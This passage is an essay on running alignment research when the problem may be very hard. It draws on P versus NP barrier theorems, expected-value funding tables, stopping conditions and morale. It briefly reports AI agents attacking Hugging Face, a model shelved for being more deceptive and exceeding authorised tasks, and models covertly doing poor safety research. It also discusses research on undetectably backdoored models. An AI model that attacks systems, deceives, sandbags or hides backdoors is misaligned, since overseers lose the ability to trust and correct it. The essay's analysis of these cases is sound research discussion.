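Many of these proposals work on different parts of the problem. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three things developers need: progress on safety, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold back when the risk is too high. The technical proposals contribute progress on safety but don't give anyone time to finish the work. A halt or a pause would provide that time by holding development back, though it wouldn't make the progress itself. Lifland suggests that a pause for security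 could come before an international halt, and such a pause is worth having even if negotiations for the halt fail.

The technical proposals can also support each other. *AI Safety* (2026) describes Scientist AI and checks on the whole system as complementary. If an agent proposed a software patch, for instance, Scientist AI would estimate what could go wrong, and a separate layer would compare that estimate with fixed limits before allowing the patch. A predictor like this could also check the work of automated alignment researchers. It might not share all of those researchers' errors, because developers would train it differently, but it would have learned from many of the same documents.

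The clearest conflict is between MIRI's halt and the more ambitious version of Leike's plan. The treaty is meant to stop development before a system can automate AI research, while Leike wants to build a system that can automate at least alignment research. Under the treaty, researchers could use existing models, and inspectors could authorise some training runs for safety. If those models were too weak, researchers would have to do the work themselves or persuade the inspectors to allow a stronger one.

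## Run a research field whose problem may be too hard

Anyone who works on one of these proposals may spend a career on something that can't be done. Theoretical computer scientists have faced that risk for more than fifty years while trying to settle whether P equals NP, and they have learned a good deal from their failures.

### Turning failure into theorems

Lance Fortnow gives an example of the P versus NP problem in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The task is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. You could easily check a proposed group, because it contains only 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. If P equals NP, a fast way exists. Most researchers think P doesn't equal NP, but they can't prove it.

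After many failed attempts, some researchers asked which kinds of proof could ever work. They found three barriers, each of which rules out a family of methods.

Relativization concerns proofs that treat programs as sealed boxes. Turing's proof about the halting problem is one, because Contrary uses Halts without depending on how Halts works. Such a proof still holds if every program can consult an "oracle", an imaginary device that instantly answers certain questions. In 1975, Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. A proof that works with every oracle would give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them, so no proof of this kind can settle whether P equals NP.

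The natural proofs barrier concerns circuits, which compute answers from simple logical operations. The most promising route to P ≠ NP had been to prove that some problem needs large circuits. To do that, researchers hoped to find a property that is easy to test for and that most functions have, but that no function computed by a small circuit has. In 1994, Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich pointed out that such a property would let people tell the output of a small circuit from random data. But modern cryptography depends on small circuits whose output looks random to every practical test. If those circuits exist, no such property does, and the kind of hardness researchers want to prove rules out this way of proving it.

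Around 1990, researchers got past the relativization barrier on some other problems by rewriting logical formulas as polynomials. In 2008, Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson described a new barrier, algebrization, using stronger oracles that also answer questions about polynomials. The polynomial methods still work with these oracles, but P and NP can be equal or different depending on the oracle, so these methods can't settle whether P equals NP either.

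A barrier doesn't make a problem unsolvable. Aaronson once found one for a smaller question about quantum computing. In *The QMA Singularity*, he calls it "not at all an insuperable barrier", though it helped explain why the question wasn't trivial.

In November 2026, AI systems solved a close relative of P versus NP. The problem concerns two formulas for a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas become enormous for larger grids. The determinant has a shortcut, but nobody had found one for the permanent, and in the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no efficient method using only addition and multiplication exists. Anthropic released a proof of his conjecture on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later that day.

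Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs finish with diagonalization, the trick behind Contrary, and that this should be what gets them past the natural proofs barrier. Fortnow notes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none of the advanced geometry that a long-running research programme had developed for this question. Researchers had learned from the barriers that some methods couldn't work, but not which method would.

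### Building on problems believed to be hard

Cryptographers don't wait for a proof that a problem is hard. They usually show that anyone who broke their system could also solve some well-studied problem quickly, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. The system is only as safe as the assumption that nobody can do this, but everyone knows what the assumption is and can try to refute it. (P ≠ NP would not be enough, because it concerns the worst case, and a cipher has to be hard to break nearly every time.)

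Well-studied assumptions can still be false. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) contains Gasarch's notes from about two years earlier on why people believed three assumptions about the minimum time needed to solve certain problems. One reason he gave was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. AI systems refuted all three assumptions in October 2026.

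One of the three concerned 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. A clever method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and people assumed that no method could do substantially better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams 2026, with Josh Alman) gave one that takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps if all else is equal. The assumption was false, but relying on it in practice would have made little difference.

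The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mattered more because many other results depended on it. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the dependent results may still be true even though the hypothesis is false. Researchers had stated them in the form "if the hypothesis is true, then...", so they knew which ones had lost their support.

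Alignment researchers could copy this habit. Many safety arguments depend on the assumption that a model that behaves well on work people can check will also behave well on work they can't. Developers who wrote down this assumption wherever they relied on it would know which systems to reconsider if an experiment refuted it.

The comparison is less comforting when it comes to repairs, because engineers may have no chance to replace a superintelligence that fails. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, expects new algorithms to break some of the cryptographic systems people use today. Engineers can replace a broken cipher, although they can't recover secrets that somebody has already read.

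### How near a proof might be

In the same post, written on 25 November, Aaronson says he feels for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". OpenAI had just shown that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n grids of numbers grows roughly as n^2.25, whereas many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that it was close to n². He was most shocked by the proof that no method can do better, because he had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

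Fortnow, writing eight days later, also believes that P ≠ NP, but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof would have to show that every efficient method fails, including every possible neural network of manageable size. He thinks researchers have no good approach to proving this, and compares using language models on it to having many cavemen work together to reach the Moon.

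A reader called Patrick objected that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months, so Fortnow is in effect predicting centuries of failure. Patrick added that somebody could once have said the same about Kepler's conjecture on the best way to stack spheres, since a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement, but people eventually proved it. This is a strong objection to the words "in my lifetime", but it doesn't answer Fortnow's complaint that nobody has a good approach now. The results OpenAI released in October didn't include P ≠ NP, "surely not for lack of trying", as Aaronson (2026) put it in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*.

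How likely a statement is to be true and how soon someone will prove it are separate questions. Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% when AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and rose to 96% after the proofs about the permanent. His view of how soon a proof might come changed far more over the same weeks. An alignment researcher could likewise be 95% sure a solution exists but only 5% sure anyone will find it within ten years.

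Aaronson and Fortnow know the same results, and their problem has an exact definition. If they can disagree this much, a similar disagreement about alignment doesn't mean one side is careless.

### What a barrier for alignment would have to show

Aaronson teaches a university course on alignment theory, which he runs like a humanities seminar. He explains in Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, that the field has no standard textbook and "no accepted body of mathematical theory". A barrier theorem for alignment would therefore need some groundwork. It would have to do five things:

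1. **Define a family of methods** by the information they use. One family might be every training method that relies only on people's scores for what a system visibly does.
2. **Find two cases that these methods can't tell apart** but that need different treatment, like the two oracles. An honest factory manager and one that is waiting for a chance to steal might earn the same score on every plan.
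3. **Show how often the bad case arises** in ordinary training. Otherwise the theorem is only about the worst case.
4. **Allow for what already works.** If the same argument would prove that nobody can train a chatbot to be polite, it contains a mistake.
5. **Identify what would get past the barrier**, such as information about what happens inside the system.

Agarwal's theorem about checkers that see only a system's answers covers much of this, but it doesn't show how often training produces the dishonest manager. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem is perhaps closer to a useful barrier, because it shows that researchers need to look for further assumptions about people.

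Two papers on Aaronson's reading list show how a barrier can redirect research. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, uses assumptions from cryptography to prove that a dishonest developer can hide a fault that no practical test will find. In a later paper, Goldwasser and others turn to a better question, which is whether people could remove such a fault without detecting it. This barrier, like Yao's example of the secret key, concerns deliberate sabotage.

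Repeated failure to solve a problem doesn't prove that known techniques can't solve it. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, asks whether people could safely draw that conclusion if AI had failed to solve a problem for ten years. He thinks probably not, because AI may not have connected all the relevant parts of mathematics by then, or the companies may have stopped trying.

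### Dividing the money

Until someone proves such a theorem, funders have to choose between projects without knowing how hard alignment is. The table below shows how much each project in an invented example would reduce the probability of catastrophe. Each project would use the whole budget.

| | Alignment is easy | Hard | Nearly impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Better training | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
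| Basic oversight research | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Slowing development | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

To get a project's expected value, multiply each reduction by the probability of that case and add up the results:

- better training: 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.14
- basic oversight research: 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.124
- slowing development: 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.16

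Slowing development is best, even though the funder sees only a 20% chance that alignment is nearly impossible. A more optimistic funder, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, gets 0.195 for better training, 0.107 for oversight research and 0.115 for slowing development, so better training is clearly best.

A much smaller shift in opinion can change the ranking. If the probability of "hard" stays at 0.4, better training overtakes slowing development once the probability of "easy" rises from 0.40 to a little over 0.43. Hardly anybody can estimate the difficulty of alignment that precisely, so the first funder shouldn't put much trust in a lead of 0.02.

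Both funders may still have reason to give oversight research some money, even though it ranks last. The first part of a budget often does more good than the last. Suppose each project achieves 60% of its benefit with a third of the budget, and the benefits add up. With the first set of probabilities, an equal split is worth 0.6 × (0.14 + 0.124 + 0.16), or about 0.25, compared with 0.16 for spending everything on slowing development.

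It would also be very valuable to find out which case is the real one. A funder who knew would choose better training if alignment is easy, oversight research if it is hard, and slowing development if it is nearly impossible. Before learning the answer, the first funder can expect this to be worth

0.4 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.30,

almost twice as much as the best single project. Real experiments give less certain answers, and the answers may come too late to use. Still, an experiment that reduces no risk directly can be worth paying for if it might change where the rest of the money goes.

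The reductions are as uncertain as the probabilities. Greenblatt thinks risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Transformer reports his estimate that international political will and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. Someone who shares his view should put larger reductions throughout the table.

### Saying what each project assumes

In 2023, Anthropic published an account of its views on safety that described three scenarios:

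| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely enough | Turn to other problems, such as deliberate misuse |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Help to find the dangers and ways to avoid them |
| Pessimistic | Essentially unsolvable | Collect evidence of this and raise the alarm |

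This is much cruder than Olah's scale, but it connects each level of difficulty with a course of action. Researchers could do the same for a single project. A team working on debate might write, "This will help if models can find each other's mistakes and be useless otherwise." That would make it harder to mistake the project's success for evidence that alignment is easy in general.

Events since 2023 don't clearly fit one scenario. The simple remedies that nearly eliminated agentic misalignment in Anthropic's tests fit the optimistic one, while Leike's lack of progress on fuzzy tasks fits the intermediate one better. Amodei, the company's chief executive, doesn't seem certain of the optimistic scenario, since Transformer reports that he has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

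Anthropic warned in 2023 that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. The labels would be more useful if the company also said what evidence would change its view of which scenario we are in.

### Publishing failures

If 20 teams each test a useless training method, and each has a 5% chance of getting a good result by luck, the chance that at least one team gets a good result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If only those teams publish, other researchers will read about the promising results and never hear of the failures. This wastes time in most fields, but in alignment somebody might also rely on the method when training a dangerous system.

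Failures are also some of the best evidence about how hard the problem is. Leike's admission that his team doesn't know why its work on fuzzy tasks failed is more informative than another good score on an easy test. OpenAI's report on models covertly doing poor safety research showed other companies what to look for in their own models.

Developers should also say what a good result does not show. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training the model. It also said that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

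### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who have spent a year and a billion dollars on a model have strong reasons to explain away a bad result. They are more likely to act on it if they decided beforehand what result would make them stop. A useful stopping condition specifies a measurement, a limit, what happens if a model exceeds it, and who may make an exception. "We will pause if we become seriously concerned" doesn't specify a measurement, a limit, or who may make an exception. For the experiment with the company accounts, a developer could promise not to let a model keep a real company's accounts if its overseers missed more than 2% of the hidden losses.

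OpenAI's first pause of 2026 was a response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements, and restarted one on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of worries about hacking. OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff use it, according to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The evaluation is closer to a real stopping condition than the pause was, because the check comes before the decision. It also covers use inside the company, where the attack began.

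In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after poor results in alignment tests. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in the tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

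This is good evidence that a company under heavy commercial pressure will sometimes give up a release because of alignment results. It is weaker evidence about what a company would do if it had more to lose by stopping. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, and it brought out GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was short. OpenAI also sets its own standards and can change them.

Retesting after each failure also makes it more likely that a badly aligned model will eventually pass. If such a model has a 10% chance of passing, and a developer tests ten equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A pass on the tenth attempt is much less reassuring than a pass on the first, unless the developer found the cause of the earlier failures and fixed it. Testers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret until the end and by reporting how many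 versions failed.

### Morale is not an estimate

In April 2022, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to "die with dignity". He meant that people should keep improving the odds of survival even if the odds stayed terrible. He counted each doubling of the odds as one point of dignity.

| Chance of survival before | After doubling the odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|
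| 1% | 2% | 1 percentage point |
| 50% | 67% | 17 percentage points |

Both rows earn one point of dignity. This may help somebody keep working even if they expect to fail, because a real improvement always counts. But the scale is a poor guide for a funder, who should care 17 times as much about the second row.

Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that the problem is easier than it looks in order to keep up one's spirits. This is sensible advice for both optimists and pessimists. If a plan depends on three convenient assumptions, each with an independent 20% chance of being true, it has less than a 1% chance of working.

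Karnofsky replied in 2023 with the phrase "success without dignity". He thought humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field barely grew and had no surprising insights. Developers might find it fairly easy to align systems of roughly human ability, and those systems might then help with the rest of the problem. He said he was relying partly on luck, and compared the likely safety measures to a bed net with large holes, which may still protect the person under it from malaria. He still thought extra effort was especially valuable, because he placed humanity nearer the second row of the table than the first.

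The two slogans encourage different moods, but neither is evidence about how hard alignment is. Someone can find Yudkowsky's attitude inspiring and still believe Karnofsky's estimate.

Pessimism does harm when it stops people from doing the work that would test it. If everyone decides that scalable oversight is hopeless and nobody tries it, it will produce no results. That would be true even if it were a good idea, so the lack of results isn't evidence that the pessimists were right. Optimism can have the same effect. Transformer reports that Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would probably be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. If he is wrong, that work might have shown it.

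People who leave also change what the field appears to believe. If half of 100 researchers give alignment a 20% chance of success and the other half give it an 80% chance, their average is 50%. If 30 of the pessimists then get discouraged and quit, the average among the remaining 70 rises to about 63%, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of how hard researchers think alignment is should therefore include those who have left.
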